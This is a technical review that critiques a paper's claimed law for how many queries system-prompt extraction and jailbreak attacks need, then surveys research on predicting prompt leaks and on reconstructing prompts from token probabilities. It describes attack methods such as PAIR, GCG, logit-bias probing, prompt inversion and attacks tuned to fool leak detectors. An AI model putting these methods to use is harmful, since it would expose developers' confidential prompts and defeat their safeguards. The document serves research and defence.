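Kaneko and Baldwin claim to have found an exact law that predicts how many queries an attack needs from the total bits required and the bits each reply leaks. The general law is wrong, although related bounds do hold. A correct law would let a developer measure the leakage and set a rate limit (the number of queries a user may send) that stops an attack before it succeeds. Their paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi where both work. They also claim to have confirmed the law on seven models, but their experiment measured information about whether an attack succeeded, not information about the system prompt.

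### The claimed minimum

The theory concerns a target $T$, which is whatever the attacker wants to learn, and a signal $Z$, which is everything the attacker observes after one query. If the attacker accepts a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, Kaneko and Baldwin claim that the number of queries $N$ must satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}.$$

If the attacker adapts each query to earlier replies, $I$ is the leakage of the most revealing query. At 0.1 bits per query and a 5% failure rate, the formula gives 44 queries. Doubling the leakage halves that number, while cutting the failure rate to 0.1% with leakage still at 0.1 bits raises it to 100.

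They also claim that a well-designed attack can match this minimum up to a constant factor. They warn on this basis that even a small fixed leak reduces the number of queries an attacker needs to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with about $1/\varepsilon$ when the replies reveal almost nothing. Their abstract describes this as a fall "from quadratic to logarithmic", although $1/\varepsilon$ is not quadratic, and no theorem in the paper derives the $1/\varepsilon$ figure. In the formula, $N$ grows without limit as $I$ approaches zero, whatever the failure rate.

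### A counterexample, and the step that fails

Suppose a prompt is equally likely to contain or not contain a certain safety exception, and the model answers truthfully when asked about it. One reply leaks 1 bit, so the attacker always succeeds with a single query. Yet the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for a failure rate of 1/1024.

The formula also fails when replies are noisy. Suppose each answer is right only 60% of the time, independently of the others, so that it leaks 0.029 bits. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the claimed minimum is 343 queries, but a majority vote over about 240 answers is enough. An attacker who stops when yes or no leads by 18 answers needs only about 90 queries on average. This stopping rule is a sequential probability ratio test, the method Kaneko and Baldwin use to argue that an attacker can reach their minimum.

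The error comes just after the proof applies Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no target, write $h(\varepsilon)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. Fano's inequality gives

$$h(\varepsilon)\ge H(T)-N\,I,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N\ge\frac{H(T)-h(\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

The proof combines the left-hand inequality with the fact that $h(\varepsilon)$ is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach $N\,I\ge\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. But these imply only that $N\,I>H(T)-\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. The published result omits the target's entropy and reverses the sign of the logarithm. With even odds, the correct bound is $(1-h(\varepsilon))/I$, which never exceeds $1/I$, however low the failure rate. For the safety exception, the bound is 0.99, so one query satisfies it.

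The argument that attackers can reach the minimum is also flawed, because it equates mutual information with an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the model's replies under the two values of the target. These quantities differ, since mutual information about a yes-or-no target can't exceed 1 bit and the divergence has no upper limit. With answers that are right 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.117 bits, about four times the mutual information. The divergence is always at least twice the mutual information, so the attack needs fewer queries than the proof suggests, and the upper bound still holds. But the upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the paper does not establish that the number of queries needed is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/I$.

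The formula is roughly right in one situation, when the target is a single yes-or-no fact and the replies are weak, independent hints. Each additional reply then reduces the error by a similar factor, so the number of queries grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the 60% example, the claimed minimum is too high by a factor of 1.4 to 4, depending on how the attacker combines the answers.

### Bounds that hold

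For an attacker who must identify one of $K$ equally likely prompts, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive

$$N\ge\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}.$$

This bound follows from Fano's inequality and is correct, as long as $I$ is the channel capacity when the attacker adapts.

They then simplify the bound. When $K$ is large enough, the bound's numerator exceeds $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ is a valid minimum for long secrets too, but a much weaker one because it leaves out the size of the secret. The table compares the two bounds at 0.1 bits per query. Its first row uses the yes-or-no form, $(1-h(\varepsilon))/I$.

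| Secret | Entropy | Claimed minimum, 5% failure | Valid minimum, 5% failure | Claimed minimum, 0.1% failure | Valid minimum, 0.1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of one rule | 1 bit | 44 | 8 | 100 | 10 |
| Four-digit number | 13.3 bits | 44 | 117 | 100 | 123 |
| Random key | 64 bits | 44 | 598 | 100 | 630 |
| Short prompt | 300 bits | 44 | 2,840 | 100 | 2,987 |

The valid minimum depends mainly on the secret and only slightly on the failure rate. A developer who relied on the claimed figure would think a single rule was safe for 43 queries, but the valid bound rules out success at that rate only for the first seven. For the short prompt, the claimed figure is too low by a factor of about 65.

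These figures assume exact recovery. For approximate copies, the inequality that Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use gives a similar bound. If a guess made without any replies would pass the test with probability $s_0$, then

$$N\ge\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1/s_0)-h(\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

If one blind guess in a million would pass, the minimum at 0.1 bits per query and 5% failure is 187 queries.

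According to MBZUAI, a service that leaks $I$ bits per query and allows $N$ queries an hour reveals at most $N\,I$ bits an hour. This bound holds as long as $I$ measures information about the prompt and, for adaptive attackers, is the channel capacity.

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, derive a bound of this kind for corporate assistants that answer questions from internal documents. Let $S$ be a secret in those documents, and let $\ell$ be the most that any reply can reveal about it, given everything the attacker has already seen. Adding up the replies gives

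$$N\ge\frac{H(S)}{\ell}$$

for complete recovery. The secret's entropy is in the numerator, where it belongs, and the bound covers adaptive attacks because $\ell$ takes earlier replies into account. One of their examples is a nine-digit project code, worth about 30 bits. An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers, each worth at most 1 bit, needs at least 30 of them to be certain of the code.

Balashov and colleagues derived this bound but did not test it. They give no measured value of $\ell$, and their curve of leakage against queries is only illustrative. It shows a defended system leaking about half of the secret in ten queries, at roughly 0.05 bits each. That total of 0.5 bits is half of a one-bit secret but less than 2% of the project code. The introduction refers to a section 4.5 that compares measured leakage with theoretical limits, but the paper has no such section. The paper also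 mentions an attacker who reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. Even at 3 bits per word, this would mean nearly 70 bits per reply, so a limit based on yes-or-no answers would not apply to a model that quotes its documents.

A valid minimum can also be far below the number of queries an attack takes. Suppose a prompt has 300 bits of entropy and each query leaks 0.3 bits on average. If every reply reveals 0.3 new bits, the attacker needs 1,000 queries to get the whole prompt and has almost no chance of guessing it after 500. If the model instead recites the prompt on average once in 1,000 queries and otherwise refuses, the attacker has an even chance of getting it within 693 queries but needs 2,995 for a 95% chance. The valid minimum for 95% success is 947 queries in both cases.

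The gap can be much larger when an attacker's queries divide the possibilities badly. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) proves this for the related problem of identifying a hidden backdoor in a model. In one family of cases, good queries split the candidates, and the number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In another, each query can single out at most one candidate, and the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, a 95% success rate in the second family requires at least 972 queries. The channel capacity of each query is still 1 bit, because an attacker who already thought a candidate had a 50% chance of being correct would learn a full bit by asking about it. The information bound based on that capacity is only nine queries.

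### The experiment on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models in four disclosure settings: the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, and the answer with both. Their attacks aimed to extract system prompts, to jailbreak models (get them to produce harmful text they should refuse), and to recover articles the researchers had trained the model to forget, which is called relearning.

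The system-prompt tests used 1,000 prompts sampled from a public dataset, and the results are averages of five runs. Each attack started from one of 20 hand-written adversarial queries and could use up to 2,000 queries. It succeeded if the recovered text reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.80 against the true prompt.

Two adaptive attacks changed the query in response to earlier replies. In PAIR, a second language model rewrote the query after each refusal. The other, a version of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appended a string of tokens to the query and adjusted them one at a time to make a compliant answer more likely. The non-adaptive attack paraphrased the starting query until a version worked or it reached the query limit.

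The paper then plots the number of queries against the estimated leakage on logarithmic scales and fits straight lines. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The table shows each model's slopes, which the paper describes as averages over the three tasks. The $p$-value is from a test of whether the adaptive slope differs from −1, and is the smallest among the individual tasks.

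| Model | Adaptive slope | Smallest $p$ | Non-adaptive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

All the adaptive slopes are close to −1, while the non-adaptive slopes are close to zero or positive for most models. The text says that every adaptive slope is statistically indistinguishable from −1 at the 5% level, but one of DeepSeek-R1's slopes differs significantly from −1. With up to 21 regressions, one such result is unsurprising. A high $p$-value doesn't confirm a slope of −1, since a test on a few scattered points can miss a real difference. The paper reports no confidence intervals for the slopes.

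The abstract also reports that attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

The paper's results for system prompts are hard to separate from those for the other tasks. According to its description of the models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only on jailbreaking, while the five open-weight OLMo and Llama models were tested on all three tasks. The results, however, present all seven models as tested on all three. The slopes for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 may therefore include no data from prompt extraction. The figures have separate panels for system prompts, but the paper gives no slope or query count for that task. For the other five models, the smallest $p$-value across the tasks is 0.230, so their slopes for system prompts are compatible with −1.

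A thousand queries is also far more than other studies of system prompts needed. Yang and colleagues got most deployed applications to leak with ten tries per query, and most disclosures in the study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took one message. The abstract's figure is a poor estimate of the effort needed to extract a typical system prompt, because it mixes three tasks and comes from attacks that started with plain requests that models often refuse.

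Kaneko and Baldwin then varied the randomness of the models' output. They lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, from 1.0 to 0.3. Nucleus sampling limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability, which they lowered from 0.95 to 0.5. Averaged over the seven models, the slopes stayed near −1 at every setting, and less random output made attacks take more queries.

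They interpret this as less leakage causing more work for the attacker, but they also describe the points as moving upward in parallel. If leakage alone determined the number of queries, the points would move up and to the left along the same line. A parallel upward shift means that the same estimated leakage now goes with more queries, so something else must also affect the number of queries. One possibility is that a less random model gives the same refusal each time, which makes repeated attempts less useful. They also call the rise in queries "exponential", but on a line with a slope of −1, halving the leakage only doubles the number of queries.

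### How far success rates explain the result

The larger problem is that $T$ means different things in the theorem and the experiment. In the theorem, $T$ is a hidden fact that exists before the attack and influences every reply, whereas in the experiment it is a yes-or-no success flag that the researchers calculate from the reply. Their proof that attackers can reach the minimum number of queries requires $T$ to stay fixed while the attacker gathers evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin assumed that each query produces a new, independent pair of $Z$ and $T$. Under that assumption, the attacker cannot accumulate evidence, because earlier replies contain no information about whether a later query will succeed. The conference version omits the assumption but still uses the success flag.

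A reply usually reveals whether the attack worked. In the jailbreak task it always does, because a safety classifier sets the success flag from the reply alone. For system prompts the flag also depends on the hidden text, but a long recital of instructions is easy to tell from a refusal. If the reply determines the flag, then $I(Z;T)$ is the entropy of the flag, which depends only on the success rate. The number of queries also depends on the success rate, so it will be related to $I(Z;T)$ whether or not leakage itself affects it.

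The next table shows this for attacks in which each query has the same independent chance of success. The last column shows the result of applying the claimed formula to the flag's entropy.

| Success rate per query | Entropy of the flag | Queries for 95% success | Claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 2,995 | 379 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 299 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 29 | 10 |
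| 50% | 1 bit | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 1 | 54 |

The query counts come from elementary probability. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the same calculation for testers who look for rare hidden triggers. For a 0.1% chance of success per query, it gives an average of 1,000 queries until the first success. It also gives 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of at least one success, using a slightly looser formula.

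The slope on a logarithmic plot is −1.18 between success rates of 0.1% and 1%, and −1.25 between 0.1% and 10%. An inverse relation close to the reported one can therefore appear even if the attacker uses no leaked information about the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin also point out that none of their adaptive results fall below the claimed minimum, but the same arithmetic guarantees this for any constant success rate up to 50%, whatever failure rate the attacker accepts.

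One of their results fits this explanation well. They report that revealing reasoning or token probabilities adds about half a bit of leakage per query and cuts the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. The limit was 2,000 queries, so "thousands" can mean 2,000 at most. If a flag that records success or failure has half a bit of entropy, and successes are rarer than failures, the success rate is 11%. At that rate, an attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success within 26 queries.

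The explanation remains a hypothesis, and some of the results don't fit it. The reported slopes for adaptive attacks are closer to −1 than to −1.2. The limit on queries could account for part of the difference. If an attack that needed 2,995 queries counted as 2,000, the slope between rates of 0.1% and 10% would be −1.14 instead of −1.25. The arithmetic also predicts a steep slope for the paraphrasing attack, but the reported slope is almost flat. As the paper acknowledges, that attack ignores token probabilities, so adding them could change the estimated leakage without changing the number of queries, which would flatten the line. In that case the estimates would depend on more than the success rate, perhaps because the estimator misses part of what the reply alone reveals.

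The appendices don't settle the question. They list the reply, the reasoning and the token probabilities as inputs to the estimator, but don't explain how the success flag enters the estimate. They don't report success rates per query, and the text gives no number for the failure rate behind the plotted counts. It is also unclear what counts as a query. The GCG attack tries many candidate tokens at each position, and without token probabilities it has to sample replies to estimate how well each candidate works. If those samples count as queries, access to token probabilities would reduce the total by making the search more efficient, even if the claimed law were false.

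A more basic fault of information about the flag as a measure of risk is that it is the same for a success rate of 1% as for one of 99%, although the first attack needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of success and the second needs one. If a model always recites its prompt, the flag has no entropy, and the claimed minimum number of queries becomes infinite. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that keeping leakage below one bit per query forces attackers to send many queries. But the flag carries a full bit only when exactly half of the attempts succeed, so practically every system would meet this standard.

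The number of queries needed also depends on how leakage varies between prompts, which the entropy of the flag doesn't show. If every prompt has a 10% chance of leaking on each attempt, the flag has 0.469 bits of entropy, and 29 queries give a 95% chance of success against any given prompt. The entropy is the same if a tenth of the prompts leak on every attempt and the rest never do, but then no number of queries succeeds against more than a tenth of them.

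MBZUAI acknowledges that the leakage figures are approximations but calls them conservative. Underestimating leakage is the dangerous error for a defender, because a figure that is half the true value doubles the number of queries that seem safe.

There appears to be no published replication of the experiment or critique of the proof. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to its own attack on personal data in an agent's memory but does not test it. Kaneko and Baldwin submitted their code with the paper, so other researchers could check whether the estimated leakage predicts the number of queries any better than the raw success rate does. A more direct test would plant random secrets of known entropy, measure how many bits the replies reveal about them, and then count the queries a separate attack needs to recover them.

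## What predicts whether a particular prompt is extracted

Kaneko and Baldwin's slopes describe averages over many attacks, but a developer needs a forecast for one prompt on one model. Researchers have proposed predicting leaks from the model's general capability, the prompt's length and format, how familiar the prompt's text is to the model, and signals inside the model as it reads a query. Much of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models. Some of these predictors also serve other purposes, such as recognising an attack or confirming a leak afterwards.

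### Model capability and the source of the prompt

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tried to extract prompts from eleven models. The prompts were 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 role descriptions. The researchers wrote five adversarial queries and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They tried all 105 on each prompt, except on GPT-4, where they used the best 15 to save money. An extraction counted as an approximate match if its ROUGE-L recall was at least 0.9. By that measure, the average share of prompts recovered ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B to 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B.

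The percentage of exact matches, in which every sentence of the prompt appeared word for word, varied much more. The table gives this percentage for five of the models.

| Model | Task instructions | Shared messages | Role descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 84.0 | 35.4 | 14.4 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 88.0 | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| Vicuna 1.3 13B | 81.0 | 56.2 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6 | 40.8 | 24.8 |
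| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 68.0 |

The smallest Llama model reproduced 84% of the task instructions exactly but only 14% of the role descriptions. A single leak rate for a model can therefore hide large differences between prompts. The prompt sources probably differ in length, topic and style, so the comparison doesn't show which property affects extraction.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also compared each model's extraction rate with its score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. They found a correlation of 0.28, which they call weak. With only eleven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with no correlation. The extraction rate rose with size among the Llama 2 models, from 91.2% at 7 billion parameters to 95.6% at 70 billion, but GPT-4 had a lower rate than GPT-3.5 (83.5% against 89.4%).

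Later studies disagree about whether larger or more capable models leak more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, tested the Pythia models, which share their training data and differ only in size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that extraction rose with size. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, compared four newer models and found that the more capable ones leaked less often. Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 66% of their tests and GPT-4o in 37%.

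Both findings can be true if capability has two opposing effects. Larger models copy long text more accurately, but the companies that make the strongest chatbots may also train them not to reveal their instructions. The Pythia models had no such training, so they would show only the improvement in copying. This explanation would also fit the capture-the-flag results of Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, in which GPT-5 did not reveal its planted code but the later GPT-5.1 did. Size may also affect leakage when nobody asks for the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), hidden words left detectable traces in stories by models with 12 billion parameters or more, but not in stories by models with 3 or 8 billion.

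The wording of the attack can also change which model looks safer. When Liang and colleagues switched from direct requests to disguised ones, the rate of exact extraction rose from 2% to 37% on Llama-2-7B but fell on two versions of GPT-4, from 79% to 65% and from 35% to 24%.

### Confidence in a recovered prompt

An attacker who has recovered a text needs to know whether it is the real prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to predict what share of the true prompt an extraction contains, given the other extractions from the same target. The method relies on agreement between extractions, since invented prompts tend to differ from one query to the next.

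When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than 90% of the time on every highlighted model except Alpaca-7B, where it was right 80% of the time. The estimate is useful to the attacker but comes too late for the developer, because it is calculated from the results of an attack.

### Length, format and familiarity

To study which properties of a prompt affect extraction, Liang and colleagues assembled 961 prompts, including leaked instructions from custom GPTs and machine-readable definitions of functions that a model can call. They first varied length, with six prompts in each of six ranges between 16 and 1,024 tokens. Longer prompts were harder to recover whole but more likely to leak a fragment. Among prompts averaging 663 tokens, Llama-2-7B output 12 consecutive tokens of the prompt in nearly every case. This pattern follows partly from the definitions of whole and partial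 recovery, because a longer prompt offers more chances both to make a copying error and to leak a fragment. Results also varied widely within each length range.

A prompt's format affected how often the model reproduced it in full. Short fragments leaked about equally often from function definitions and ordinary instructions of similar length. However, the model almost never reproduced a long natural-language prompt in full, but it did reproduce some function definitions completely, including their web addresses and generated keys. This surprised Liang and colleagues, who had expected readable text to be easier to repeat.

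They proposed familiarity as an explanation and measured it by perplexity. For a prompt $p$ of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(p)=\Pr(p)^{-1/n},$$

where $\Pr(p)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Familiar text has low perplexity.

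In 748 cases on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5B, prompts with low perplexity tended to leak more, and those above 50 leaked relatively little. But most prompts on Phi-1.5B had low perplexity and still rarely leaked. Liang and colleagues describe the link between familiarity (low perplexity) and leakage as strong. However, the two correlations they report in that analysis, 0.89 and 0.92, are between the perplexity of the original prompt and that of the recovered text. An accurate copy has the same perplexity as its original, so these correlations don't show that familiar prompts leak more often.

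An experiment that changed the prompts gives more direct evidence, some of it against the hypothesis. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B. Its last column gives the share of prompts from which the attack recovered at least three consecutive tokens.

| Version of the prompts | Average perplexity | Exact extraction | Three-token fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 37% | 75% |
| Reworded to be more familiar | 24.0 | 67% | 86% |
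| Reworded to be less familiar | 52.0 | 59% | 87% |
| Unfamiliar tokens inserted | 78.1 | 14% | 85% |

Both rewordings raised exact extraction, including the one that raised perplexity. Liang and colleagues suggest that machine-written rewordings are familiar to a language model whatever their perplexity. If so, perplexity is a poor measure of familiarity. Inserting odd tokens reduced exact extraction, but attackers recovered short fragments slightly more often than before. A model that skips one odd token no longer produces an exact copy, even if it reveals everything else. The standard deviations for exact extraction are between 6 and 20 percentage points, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

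### Why perplexity is not mutual information

Perplexity depends only on the prompt and the model, and a developer can calculate it before any user sends a message. Mutual information also depends on the responses, so a model that answers every query with the same refusal leaks nothing about the prompt, whatever its perplexity.

If a model recites its whole prompt, perplexity does affect the number of bits, but in the opposite direction from the leak rate that Liang and colleagues observed. Suppose the attacker's expectations match the model's own predictions. The pointwise mutual information of a full recital is then

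$$-\log_2\Pr(p)=n\log_2\mathrm{PPL}(p).$$

A 100-token prompt contains 300 bits at a perplexity of 8 and 500 bits at a perplexity of 32. A less predictable prompt of the same length therefore reveals more bits when it leaks, though it may leak less often. Any study that relates bits to extraction must measure the information in a prompt separately from the probability that the prompt is extracted.

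### Signals inside the model

Liang and colleagues also looked for traces of copying in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel. For each head, they averaged the weights linking each prompt token to its counterpart in the output.

In three successful extractions, eight to ten heads had unusually high values, and they tended to be the same heads across prompts. Three failed extractions did not show this pattern. Six cases are too few to estimate how reliable the indicator is. Computing it also requires the generated text, so it describes how a model copies its prompt but can't be used to predict whether the model will do so.

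In August, *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LeakGauge, which works before the model writes anything. LeakGauge adds a fixed sentence after the user's message, worded as the model's statement that it will give its system prompt. The model processes its entire input in one pass and assigns a probability to each token. LeakGauge records the probabilities for the added sentence, and a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters turns them into a risk score.

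For the main training run, Zhang, Dong and colleagues used 12,787 pairs of a system prompt and a query. They labelled each pair by whether the query was adversarial or an ordinary question from a public dataset, not by whether the model leaked. They kept 30% of the 212 prompts and 30% of the 83 attack templates out of training.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial query gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Across eleven open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it ranged from 0.947 to 0.998 on unseen prompts, from 0.946 to 0.994 on unseen attacks, and from 0.944 to 0.991 when both were new. In this last test, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary queries also flagged 87% to 97% of adversarial ones.

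Another version replaced the fixed sentence with the first 20 tokens of the actual system prompt, which comes closer to measuring how readily a model would start to recite that prompt. It scored lower, between 0.813 and 0.962 when both prompt and attack were new. But the labels still marked attacks rather than leaks, so the comparison doesn't show which version better predicts leaks.

The scores are high partly because adversarial queries differ so much from search-style questions. Even with an unrelated sentence about planning a weekend trip, the scores on nine models were between 0.64 and 0.83. Zhang, Dong and colleagues therefore tested LeakGauge on 550 harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as asking the model to keep the exact wording of an email the user had pasted in. LeakGauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of them on Llama-3.1-8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2. With a different sentence, which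 describes what the user is asking for, LeakGauge caught more attacks on both models, and false alarms fell to 9.6% on GLM-5.2 but rose to 8.9% on Llama.

### Predicting an attack and predicting a leak

A detector can identify attacks perfectly without predicting which of them will succeed. Suppose half of all queries are adversarial, half of those cause a leak, and ordinary queries never do. A detector that scores every adversarial query above every ordinary one, but ranks the adversarial ones at random, has an AUROC of 1.0 for attacks. Its AUROC for leaks is 0.83, because it ranks every ordinary query below every query that leaks. On adversarial queries alone, its AUROC for leaks is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

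LeakGauge's risk score has some connection with actual leaks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues calculated the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's average internal state before successful attacks and before failed ones. Adding that difference to the model's state generally raised both the score and the share of the prompt that appeared in the response.

They also optimised strings of extra tokens to make attacks stronger, and 46.9% of these attacks recovered at least half of the prompt. LeakGauge flagged 78.2% of the successful attacks. The results don't include the share of failed attacks it flagged, so we can't tell whether the score separates successful attacks from failed ones. When the attacker also optimised the tokens to lower the risk score, LeakGauge flagged only 8.0% of successful attacks. Adding a second detector with a differently worded sentence raised this to 97.6%, but it fell to 75.5%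 when the attacker targeted both detectors.

Dong and colleagues trained their detector on whether the model actually leaked its prompt. They paired each of 212 system prompts with each of 44 adversarial queries (9,328 pairs) and collected one deterministic answer and 16 random samples per pair. A pair counted as a leak if any answer revealed the main content of the prompt, including in translation or code. The detector is a logistic regression on the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers it has computed by the end of the input. On unseen prompts and unseen attacks, its AUROC was 0.936 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.928 for Llama-3.1-8B. Every query was adversarial, so the detector had to separate successful attacks from failed ones.

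This is the best evidence that something measurable before the answer predicts a leak, but it concerns pairs of prompt and query rather than prompts alone. If some attacks work on nearly every prompt and others on almost none, a detector can score well by recognising the strong attacks, even if it can't tell which prompts are weak. Ranking many prompts under the same attack would test whether it can. Dong and colleagues propose using their method to assess how fragile individual system prompts are.

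The number of tries matters here too. On GPT-4o, random sampling exposed 1,780 pairs that had not leaked in the deterministic answer, about half of all leaked pairs.

### A test across individual prompts

No published study seems to have calculated mutual information, or its pointwise version, for many individual prompts and compared it with how often attacks extract them, although a limited search could have missed one. Fairoze and colleagues come close by estimating how many bits different user queries reveal, but they don't compare system prompts.

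The missing test would use many prompts on one model. A researcher could take 200 varied prompts and write 16 versions of each that differ in one detail, such as a refund limit, so that the version in use has 4 bits of entropy. The researcher would then send ordinary queries and use the model's token probabilities to calculate exactly how much each answer reveals about the version. With 20 queries per prompt and 20 answers per query, the test would need 80,000 answers and about 1.3 million scoring runs, which is feasible with a small open-weight model.

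The researcher would then use separate adversarial queries to measure extraction. They would run the same attacks on each prompt, with the same number of tries, and record how often the replies gave the correct detail and how often they gave the rest of the prompt. If both measurements came from the same replies, they could correlate just because of how they were calculated, as can happen with the success flag in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment.

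The model should leak at an intermediate rate under these attacks. Of the applications Yang and colleagues tested, 89% leaked, and a rate that high would leave little difference between prompts to predict. The analysis should also check on held-out prompts whether leakage predicts extraction better than length, format, perplexity and the presence of a protective instruction do. With 200 prompts, a correlation of 0.28 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.40, which excludes zero.

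The correlation between leakage in normal use and extraction under attack may be weak for some kinds of detail. An unused API key affects no ordinary answer, so it leaks almost nothing in normal use, but one adversarial query may extract it. A refund limit affects many answers, so customers may work it out even if the model always refuses to recite its instructions. The 200 prompts should include both kinds of detail, with separate results for each. A strong correlation would let developers estimate the risk of extraction from normal traffic, without having to attack their own prompts.

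## Reconstructing a prompt from token probabilities and ordinary answers

An attacker can recover a prompt without asking for it through language model inversion, which infers the prompt from the model's output. One method is to train a second model, called an inverter, on many known prompts and their outputs, then give it the output of an unknown prompt. Another is to search for an input that reproduces the observed output. Training the target model to refuse requests for its prompt doesn't help much, because the attacker never makes such a request.

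Most inversion studies test user prompts (the messages users type), and only a few test system prompts. Results for one don't carry over to the other. Results also depend heavily on whether the attacker sees token probabilities or only text.

### One step of token probabilities

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most of these probabilities are tiny and never affect the visible text, but Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that they still carry traces of the prompt. The researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Many words later, the model's overall prediction had hardly changed, but the exact values it computed for individual tokens still differed.

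They then trained an inverter on 2.33 million instructions. Its input was the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B assigned to the first token after a hidden prompt of up to 64 tokens. It recovered 27% of held-out prompts word for word, and 23% from the chat version of the model. Its mistakes often kept the form of a prompt but changed the names. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck and the Nobel Prize as one about J.D. Salinger and the Pulitzer. An inverter given a single text answer instead of the probabilities recovered no prompt exactly, although its token F1 was 65, compared with 76 for the first inverter.

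Few services return all these probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes work them out. Some interfaces let users add a logit bias to a token's score before the model picks the next token. The smallest bias that makes the model pick a given token shows the gap between that token's score and the highest score. A binary search finds this bias in a few queries, and the attacker repeats the search for every token in the vocabulary.

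### PILS and the low-dimensional subspace

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), which needs far fewer probabilities per step and can therefore use many more steps.

A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens first computes a hidden state $h$, a list of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is much smaller than $V$. It multiplies $h$ by a fixed vector $w_i$ for each token $i$ to get that token's score, and then scales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The scaling cancels out when we compare two tokens:

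$$\log p_i-\log p_V=(w_i-w_V)\cdot h.$$

Each comparison gives one linear equation in the $D$ unknown numbers of $h$. Together, $D$ independent comparisons determine $h$ up to a fixed linear transformation, which the inverter can learn to handle. Since $h$ determines all $V$ probabilities, the other tokens add no information, so the compression is lossless and preserves the mutual information with the prompt. Some tokens have nearly identical vectors, so Nazir and colleagues used $D+100$ randomly chosen tokens.

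For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277. The attacker could therefore collect 21 steps with fewer probabilities than one step required before. Later steps help because a chat model often addresses parts of a request only later in its answer.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), by Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, introduced one of these methods, output2prompt, which uses only text.

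| Hidden user prompts | Morris and colleagues, 1 step | output2prompt, text only | PILS, 16 steps | PILS, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out instructions | 23.4 | 21.1 | 40.5 | 51.1 |
| Programming requests | 8.2 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 60.5 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 6.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

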